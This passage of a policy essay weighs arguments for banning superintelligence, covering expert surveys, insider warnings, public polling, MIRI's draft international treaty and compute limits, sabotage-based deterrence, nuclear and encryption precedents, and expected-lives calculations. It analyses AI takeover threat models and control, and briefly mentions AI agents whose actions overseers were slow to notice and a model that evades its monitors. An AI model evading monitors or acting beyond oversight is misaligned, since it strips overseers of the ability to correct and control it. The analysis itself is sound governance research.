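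Grace's group makes a more modest claim for the survey, which seems right. People used to say that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. That is a reason to investigate the risk, but it doesn't measure the risk, so an argument for a ban that starts from "experts say 10%" needs other support for that figure.

### Warnings from inside the companies

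Company insiders know things that academics don't, including what unreleased models can do. They also have more reason to shade the truth.

In September 2026 several AI researchers spoke out within days of each other. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Another Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, CBS News reported. The safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as quoted in Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Company leaders urged governments and rivals to restrain the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the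 AI race* (2026).

Critics have long distrusted such warnings. An essay in Flux on why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" suggests that AI builders find it far easier to draw attention to a hypothetical threat than to fix the harms they already cause. Companies may also hope that describing their product as a possible threat to the world will attract investors, or that licensing rules will keep out smaller competitors. China has made a similar charge, calling the American companies' proposal for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

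The charge works better against some proposals than others. Large companies could well profit from a licence that only they can afford, but it is much harder to see how they would profit from the Sanders and Casar bill, which would ban what they are trying to build. Some witnesses also acted against their own interests. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world, and Bengio is an academic.

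A bad motive doesn't make a warning false, but a speaker's motives matter a good deal when the only reason to believe a claim is that the speaker made it. The fair approach is to discount company leaders' estimates whether they are alarming or reassuring, since an executive with a model to sell has reasons to give either kind. Doing so does little to weaken the case for concern, because Grace's survey did not depend on executives.

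*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, suggests why people who believe these warnings go on building AI. Its signatories say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If every company would prefer a general slowdown but would lose by slowing first, they can all sincerely ask for restraint without slowing down themselves. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the same incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

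The statement is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests. Its signatories ask the American government to support developing tools for pacing automated AI research, but not to slow anything now, so signing commits them to little. They were also self-selected, and their number doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree.

### What the public thinks

Most Americans say they are worried about AI as a threat to humanity, but the share depends on the question asked. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk of this in September 2026. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were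 concerned about a potential threat to human survival. People can be concerned about something without thinking it likely, so the later questions were easier to agree with. The warnings that September probably raised the later figures too.

These answers are weak evidence for the premises. Few respondents have any special knowledge of alignment, and 85% of the chatbot users in the YouGov poll found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, which is odd if they also expect them to lead to extinction. People may well mean something by their answers, but they are not behaving as though they thought machines would probably kill their children.

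Polls are much better evidence of what people want, which makes them directly relevant to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and its condition of public buy-in. The signatories have a good case on that condition. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI.

Support for particular rules moves with the options on offer:

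- In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This adds together people who would accept it one day and people who never would.
- In October 2026, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The question proposed no remedy.
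- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- That same month, 68% of voters backed the Sanders and Casar bill, with its pause and its permanent ban, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

A campaigner could cite the last result as evidence that the public wants a ban, and an AI company could cite the CBS result as evidence that it doesn't. Both results may be accurate, since someone can want ordinary AI to continue but superintelligence never to arrive, and people can take "pause" to mean either slowing down or stopping. The pollsters used different samples as well as different questions, so the results don't show exactly how much the wording contributed to the difference. The safest reading is that most Americans want more restraint than they have now, but that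 support for a permanent ban is less certain.

Milder rules are at least as popular. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Rules against misuse would address that fear, and people could support them without accepting the premise that AI will seek power.

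Hardly any of these questions mention a trade-off. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and most also thought it highly important to grow the economy. Respondents did not have to choose between these goals, though a legislator might have to.

### Does the scenario distract from present harms?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, is among those who argue that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and lost jobs. Mueller makes a similar complaint about the myth of AGI. If they are right, the scenario does harm even when it leads to no new laws.

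*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi showed different groups headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits, and then measured what people worried about. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or unemployment. Participants in every group remained more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

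Hoes doesn't seem to have hoped for this result, since she announced it by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* criticizes that contrast and argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. AP-NORC's respondents fit this pattern, since they were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under control.

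The experiments are good evidence against the idea that ordinary people worry less about one risk when they worry more about another. But they measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of years of news coverage, and their subjects were not legislators. Worrying about a second risk takes little extra time, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition, and a regulator with ten engineers can't assign all of them to both.

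Critics such as AI Now are mostly talking about this kind of attention, so the experiments don't refute them. Testing their claim would require different evidence, such as a comparison of hearings, budgets and bills before and after extinction became a popular subject. The California example from Swoboda and colleagues goes against the critics, but it covers only one state in one year.

How much attention superintelligence takes away from other AI harms also depends on the rule. If a law requires companies to report serious incidents, the same officials can learn about both a discriminatory hiring system and a model that evades its monitors. A bill devoted entirely to superintelligence does much less for someone who has lost a job to a chatbot. Public concern doesn't guarantee either kind of law. Few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, according to Ortutay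 and Sanders, so a politician can't count on winning votes by acting on AI.

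## Historical comparisons and proposals for international control

Even if all five risk premises are true, a ban on superintelligence reduces the danger only if governments can enforce it. They would have to agree on limits, detect violations and stop them. Nobody has tried this with advanced AI, so the evidence consists of detailed proposals and governments' past attempts to control other technologies.

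### Bostrom's strategies

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommended differential technological development rather than a permanent ban. This means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He conjectured that if research in general continues, people will eventually develop every important capability that technology can provide. If so, governments can at most influence the order in which technologies arrive. For AI, the aim would be to have reliable alignment methods before anyone builds a superintelligence, so a delay is useful only if people use it to work on safety.

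He also wanted developers to collaborate, because competitors are tempted to skimp on safety. In a 2016 mathematical model of such a race, by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the danger rises with the number of teams. It also rises when the teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risks. Inspections that only reveal rivals' progress could therefore make a race more dangerous.

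A more drastic remedy is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. The decision-maker could be a world government, or a country or AI system that nobody else could resist. A singleton could end a race by decree, but if it had bad goals, nobody else would have the power to correct it.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) set out criteria for judging policies. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities of people with different political views, without choosing a political theory themselves. One criterion is how much good safety work a policy would lead to, and another is whether it would prevent catastrophic failures of coordination. They also think the benefits of superintelligence should not be wasted, and should preferably come soon enough for people alive today to enjoy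 them. A ban lasting decades might do well on the first two criteria but would do badly on the last.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that coordination failures might be easier to prevent if some actor gained a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to stabilise the world. Other governments may act before they know how that actor would use it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats it as deeply uncertain whether AI could give a country such an advantage, because the country would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. But a rival might start a war to prevent a country from gaining this advantage, even if it only feared that this could happen.

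### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

In November 2025 the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty with commentary. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, which could act only by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body responsible for daily work.

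The treaty limits how much computing power developers may use to train a model. The table shows the limits and how long a training run of each size would take on 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI data centres.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site | A week to two years |
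| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with a few possible exceptions | More than two years |

The prohibition would start at about one hundredth of the computing power used in the largest training runs of 2025. Existing models would stay legal, but any further training of them could use no more than 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limits are low because nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would need.

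The treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility within 120 days. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty would allow, or training large new ones. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so one method would be to permit only slow cables.

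Better algorithms would steadily weaken these limits. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and thinks the recent trend is much faster. Even at the slower rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Someone could then train a model with that ability in a week on 16 unmonitored chips.

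The draft therefore also restricts research into better AI chips, better training methods for general-purpose AI, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Work on specialised systems, such as medical ones, would remain legal. Officials could interview researchers, track who employs them and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI thinks this may be feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and any of them could come up with a new training method.

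The treaty is weakest against its two leading members, the United States and China. Inspecting a suspicious, undeclared site requires the consent of the whole executive council, so either country could block inspections of its own territory. The other would still have spies and satellites, and whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. Between these two countries, the treaty ultimately depends on the threat of "protective actions", which any member could take if these sources produced credible evidence of cheating. Such actions include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes.

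### What the draft assumes and gives up

MIRI rejects less demanding plans. It thinks a halt must begin before anyone trains a dangerous system, because developers cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. It expects alignment to be so difficult that the halt might have to last decades, and it doesn't trust early AI systems to solve the problem. It also thinks resilience would not be enough, because a superintelligence would probably make possible at least one technology too dangerous to defend against.

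MIRI also assumes that a pause must cover every country. If the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, they might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. A reader who finds alignment easier than MIRI does might accept most of the plan but want a shorter halt, and MIRI itself says a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially.

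The proposal also concedes that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It accepts that governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers, although MIRI thinks a superintelligence would concentrate power far more. The proposal admits that the political will does not exist, and MIRI adds that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

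The draft regulates training much more tightly than use because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to building a superintelligence. A year later, METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that current models can. Under the draft, people could keep using those models, and a small illegal project could use them to do research. MIRI foresaw this problem and wrote that governments would then need more invasive controls on how people use AI, so a treaty written today would have to be stricter than its draft.

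### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A competing proposal could begin without a treaty. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence rather than let itself be dominated. If every great power expects this, none has much to gain by rushing ahead. The three called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Sabotage could start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

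Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. Hendrycks's main example of a trigger is a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that AI takes over research gradually, so a country can keep advancing without crossing an obvious line. It adds that the final stage may be too fast for rivals to notice and respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan's proponents acknowledge.

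Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most projections put the final stretch at months to years, and that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. This answers the complaint about vagueness well, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about visibility, because research on a company's own servers is harder to detect than a national power cut. Even OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing in July 2026, and a foreign intelligence agency might well take longer.

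Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected, according to MIRI. AI developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one if somebody interferes. In the few war games MIRI describes, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM may not prevent superintelligence. They want it to last for some years, until countries can agree on a system with proper verification.

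During those years, better security could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise countries not to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But a laboratory needs strong security to stop criminals from stealing its models, and some of the same measures would also keep saboteurs out.

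The most serious objection is about the size of the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why nuclear deterrence works. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of the attempt. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize *V* satisfies

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π.

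If *D* is 100, *I* is 1 and π is 10%, the prize has to be worth more than 910. The threshold rises as retaliation becomes more certain or more destructive. The paper assumes that the winner of a race to AGI, if its system is aligned, dominates everyone, so nobody can retaliate. A misaligned system ruins the country that waited as well as the country that raced, so waiting doesn't protect a country.

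MAIM makes racing less attractive, but perhaps not by enough to deter governments. If a government values victory at a thousand times the cost of trying, and thinks it would win half the time if left alone, its rivals would have to be able to stop it more than 99.8% of the time to make trying a bad bet. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make the related point that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Fear of a wider war would deter a government much more readily than fear of losing some data centres, so MIRI expects effective threats to spread to targets unrelated to AI, which it considers far more dangerous.

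Other strategists want to reduce the stakes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making states more resilient so that they feel less need for an all-out race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats of preventive war. These ideas are attractive if the main danger is a panicked reaction to a rival's success. They offer much less protection against a system that neither side can control, because a country cannot ride out a takeover that succeeds, as the takeover premise assumes it would.

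The treaty and the sabotage plan both combine threats with inspections. MIRI's treaty ultimately relies on the threat of force, while Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats will lead to inspections. The proposals differ mainly in timing. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture or concentration of advanced chips, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how much of a laboratory's research AI is doing.

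### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Supporters of international control often cite nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, and finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, for instance as a warning about what will fail. The differences still matter for anyone who cites nuclear treaties as evidence that a ban would work.

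Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both have a physical bottleneck. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the most capable AI needs specialised chips. The chip supply chain is in some ways easier to control. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the main processors. But the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls to a third each year, while the uranium needed for a bomb stays the same. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon. If that amount fell as fast as AI's computing needs, it would be about 300 grams after four years.

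A trained model is also much easier to spread than a bomb. Anyone who steals its weights, the numbers that make up the model, can copy them without limit and run the model on far fewer chips than training required. Hatz notes that this has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

Larger AI projects are easier to detect. MIRI thinks that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects difficulty below 100. Chips emit no radiation, but large data centres use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities with more than 1,400 cameras, so inspecting a few hundred data centres seems feasible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds plausible similarities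 between the two tasks, including the need to protect secrets and count civilian equipment across a whole country. It predicted that states would tolerate less intrusion over AI because they gave AI security a low priority, though that could change as the risks became more pressing.

The number of actors is a bigger problem. Governments ran the first nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI, and many developers are not far behind them. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states well below what it would have been. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and built its own. Four exceptions in more than fifty years is a respectable record for a nonproliferation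 policy, but a ban on superintelligence could fail completely because of a single exception.

Civilian value makes AI harder to control as well. The NPT offers its members peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections, and MIRI's proposal would similarly let members keep their chips and existing models. Inspectors can usually distinguish civilian from military uses of uranium because weapons need much higher enrichment than most power stations. General-purpose AI has no similar dividing line, since the ability to write good software is useful both to a bank and to a project trying to build a superintelligence.

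Nuclear history also suggests that an early agreement is unlikely. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to an analysis by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. MIRI's draft avoids the Baruch Plan's mistake by giving China an equal veto, but in doing so it asks the United States to give up its lead, which President Trump does not want to do. Countries also failed to agree in 1946 even though they had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and nobody has yet seen what a superintelligence can do.

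Enforcement would be hardest against the United States and China, where someone is most likely to build a superintelligence. As precedents for protective actions, MIRI cites Stuxnet, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025, but none of these targets had nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb a data centre is believable against a small country that breaks the rules, but much less believable against the United States or China.

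### Encryption and blinding lasers

The American attempt to restrict encryption shows that controls on software can be evaded and can create lasting security risks. Until 1996 the government classed cryptographic techniques as military goods, and companies could generally export only products with short, weak keys. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years without bringing charges. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which people could export legally and scan back into a computer. In January 1997 a student at Berkeley broke a message encrypted at the permitted 40-bit strength in three and a half hours. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls, but in 2015 researchers found that the weak keys were still in use and endangered many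 websites.

The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, but they could not keep it from anyone determined to get it. Algorithms and model weights resemble encryption because they are information and can be copied easily. The chips needed for a large training run are more like uranium, because they are physical goods that are hard to smuggle in large numbers. MIRI's treaty can work only if it controls both the information and the chips. Its research restrictions are the part most likely to fail as the encryption rules did, although a new training method that still needs a large data centre is less dangerous than one that runs on a laptop.

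The agreement on blinding lasers is a more encouraging case because it shows that countries can sometimes renounce a weapon before it becomes a normal part of war. In 1995, states agreed not to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists the agreement as an arms control success.

Blinding lasers were easy to give up, however, because armies gained little from blinding soldiers when they had other ways to stop them, and they kept their lasers for aiming and measuring distance. MIRI also points out that the agreement does not try to stop anyone from ever testing such a weapon or making one by accident, as a ban on superintelligence would have to. States have cheated when a weapon seemed more valuable. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then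 secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes that agreements are harder to sustain when many actors can get the technology and when one country's cheating gives others a reason to cheat. The second problem applies to superintelligence if governments expect to control what they build, a point also at issue in the dispute between Lord Markham and Des Browne. If they expect it to destroy them too, they have no reason to cheat, and superintelligence would be easier to renounce than the laser. A ban therefore requires governments to believe the misalignment premise, and its being true is not enough. Even then, a government or company that was sure it had solved alignment could break the agreement in good faith.

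### Followers, copies and falling costs

A limit on the leading developers does little if others soon overtake them. In late 2025, MIRI estimated that China was six months behind the United States, and critics of MAIM also put the gap at only months. Some developers also publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download and modify them. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above MIRI's limit. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, and MIRI accepts that people will go on using them.

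Followers can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In January 2025 DeepSeek improved several smaller models with about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1. A standard approximation for the size of a training run is

FLOP = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are short pieces of text. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the examples would have had to average tens of thousands of tokens each for the run to reach 10^22 FLOP. It was very probably smaller, so a similar run would need no approval under MIRI's treaty.

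Distillation is a serious problem for a country that pauses alone, because its rivals can learn from its best models while it waits. It is less serious for a worldwide halt, because distillation mostly transfers abilities that some model already has. It would help followers reach the frontier but do much less to help anyone go beyond it.

Falling training costs threaten both kinds of halt. According to MIRI, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around $1 million. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, training a model of the same ability will cost about $12,000 after four years, even if chips get no cheaper. The technical body could lower the limits. In an emergency, the draft lets it do so immediately for up to 30 days. But it could not lower them indefinitely, because they would eventually cover ordinary home computers, which MIRI does not want anyone to monitor.

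Compute limits are therefore easiest to enforce at the start, while dangerous training still needs thousands of chips in places that inspectors can find. This is a good reason to prepare early, whenever superintelligence might arrive, but it also makes a decades-long halt look doubtful unless the research restrictions work extremely well. If they failed and the threefold trend continued for ten years, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today would need only about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, which would take little more than a day on 16 H100s.

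## Weighing the risk against the cost of regulation

Even a rule that governments could enforce might do more harm than good. MIRI concedes that its proposed halt would mean giving up useful AI, so the policy premise is true of the halt only if the halt reduces the danger enough to make up for that loss. Some people think the danger is so great that such losses hardly matter.

### Is a 10% risk too high?

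MIRI's paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calls a 10% chance of extinction "unacceptable". MIRI compares AI with the nuclear industry, where governments require strict safeguards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. If those safeguards are reasonable, it would be very strange to ignore a 10% chance of extinction.

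This argument supports doing something about AI more strongly than it supports halting it. Nuclear regulators mostly make reactors safer and let them run. If they shut one down, its customers can get electricity elsewhere, but a safe superintelligence might have no substitute. Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on the benefit, so a patient may accept a 10% chance of dying from an operation but not from a haircut. The 10% figure also comes from surveys, which are a better measure of opinion than of the actual danger.

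### Precaution in international law

Under the precautionary principle, as states formulated it in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this principle obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction.

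One argument for applying the precautionary principle to AI has two parts. First, the principle began in environmental law but now extends to public health and food safety, so it should cover dangerous technologies in general. Second, human rights treaties protect the right to life, and the UN Human Rights Committee interprets that right as a duty to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody has died yet. In a case against Australia, the committee considered harm from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. Private companies have no direct duties under these treaties, so states would have to regulate them.

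Both parts are open to dispute. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. Druzin and colleagues also describe a weaker reading, in which precaution permits states to regulate but doesn't oblige them to. That would still help a government defend its AI rules in a trade dispute. On a stronger reading, developers would have to prove that their systems are safe, much as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence demands. In a 2010 case about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in this way.

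Even a firm legal duty would leave open which rule to adopt, and Druzin and colleagues don't choose one. They distinguish cost-benefit analysis, used to judge whether a given level of safety is worth its cost, from cost-effectiveness analysis, used to find the least costly way to reach it. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks regulators facing a catastrophe of unknown probability should allow a large margin of safety but still choose the least costly means. On this view, regulators would need evidence that testing and reporting would not be enough before imposing a ban.

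Sunstein also objected that a strong precautionary principle can forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each might do serious harm. In the case of AI, a ban would also threaten irreversible damage if a superintelligence could cure diseases that kill millions of people.

### An example with eight billion lives

One way to compare the two dangers is to count expected lives, meaning the number at stake multiplied by the probability of losing them. For the eight billion people now alive,

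expected lives saved = 8 billion × risk of extinction × share of the risk that the rule removes.

A rule that removes a tenth of the risk saves 80 million expected lives if the risk is 10%, and 800,000 if it is 0.1%.

The rule may also delay AI that would have saved lives. About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). If a superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, each day of delay would mean 170,000 more deaths, or 17,000 if it would prevent only a tenth of them. The table shows how long a delay could last before it led to more deaths than the rule prevented.

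| Risk without the rule | Expected lives saved | Break-even delay if AI would prevent all deaths | Break-even delay if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | 15 months | 13 years |
| 1% | 8 million | 47 days | 15 months |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | 5 days | 47 days |

A one-year moratorium therefore passes the test at a risk of 10%, even if AI would end all death. At 1%, it passes only if AI's benefits are more modest, and at 0.1% it fails in both cases. But a reporting rule that cut a 0.1% risk by only a hundredth would still save 80,000 expected lives, so it would be worthwhile if it delayed AI by less than half a day.

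A more effective rule can justify a longer delay, but only up to a point. If the risk is 10%, a ban could save at most 800 million expected lives. A 20-year delay would lose about 1.2 billion lives if AI would have prevented all deaths, and about 120 million if it would have prevented a tenth of them. The case for a halt lasting decades therefore depends on doubting the most optimistic claims about what AI could do, or on thinking the risk is well above 10%.

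The example counts deaths rather than years of life. Most people who die on a given day are old, while extinction would also kill the young, so counting years would favour the rule unless AI could also reverse ageing.

### Objections to the calculation

In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that calculations weighing AI risk against the cost of regulation have no proper foundation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. There is no record of AI catastrophes and no precise model of them, so estimates of their probability are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and more research could show this. Their example is the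 asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question.

They are right that nobody knows which row of the table is correct. But a government that leaves AI alone is also acting on a judgement about the risk, whether or not it puts a number on it. The asteroid example supports precaution more than they intend. Astronomers responded to a speculative 2% estimate by taking more measurements, and they had years to do so. If the last chance to deflect the asteroid had come before the measurements were complete, governments would have had to act on the 2% estimate.

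The calculation also leaves out dangers that the rule creates. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. It could drive research into secret military projects, or give a government powers that it later abuses. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended. These side effects matter most when the original risk is small. A rule that removes a tenth of a 10% risk lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, so it would still make extinction less likely even if it added a little danger elsewhere. If the risk is only 0.1%, the same rule lowers it by 0.01 percentage points, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that the rule leads to a war that kills everyone would cancel the whole benefit.

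Counting future people strengthens the case for delay. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Cutting a 0.1% extinction risk by a tenth then saves 100 million expected lives, enough to justify a delay of about a year and a half even if AI would have ended all death. Cutting a 10% risk by a tenth would justify a delay of about 160 years. Some philosophers think it is very bad if these people never exist, while others think it harms nobody. No measurement of AI can settle this disagreement, which affects the answer more than most of the evidence about AI does. This kind of argument also calls for wariness because, if the future population is large enough, it can justify almost any restriction on the basis of almost any risk.

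Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore treat licensing developers differently from funding defences, even if the two would save equally many lives. The principle is attractive, but it applies to the developers as well, since most people never agreed to let a few companies risk their lives, and many could reasonably refuse. The objection is a good reason to demand more evidence for a law that carries prison sentences than for one that makes companies report incidents, but it doesn't show that the state must leave developers free to build whatever they like.

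### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the superintelligence scenario, now argues that even a high risk may be worth taking. Everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine, so he compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as others often do. He considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work.

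In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which raises their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. A failure kills everyone at once. If the chance of failure is *x*, building the system raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% passes.

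The 97% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that success would add 1,400 years of life. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. With the full 1,400 years but a discount rate of 3% a year on future life, it would be about 44%. Both figures are still far above 10%, so MIRI can't assume that a 10% risk is unacceptable to someone who cares only about people now alive and expects AI to extend their lives.

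But the model compares building a superintelligence immediately with never building one, and few people want either. Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. If *p* is the risk today and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *m*₀ is the annual death rate now (1 in 40) and *m*₁ is the rate after success (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is not to wait. The table applies the formula to several cases. In these, a fall of 10% a year means that a risk of 50% becomes 45% after one year.

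| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No wait | No wait | 1.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 20% | No wait | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

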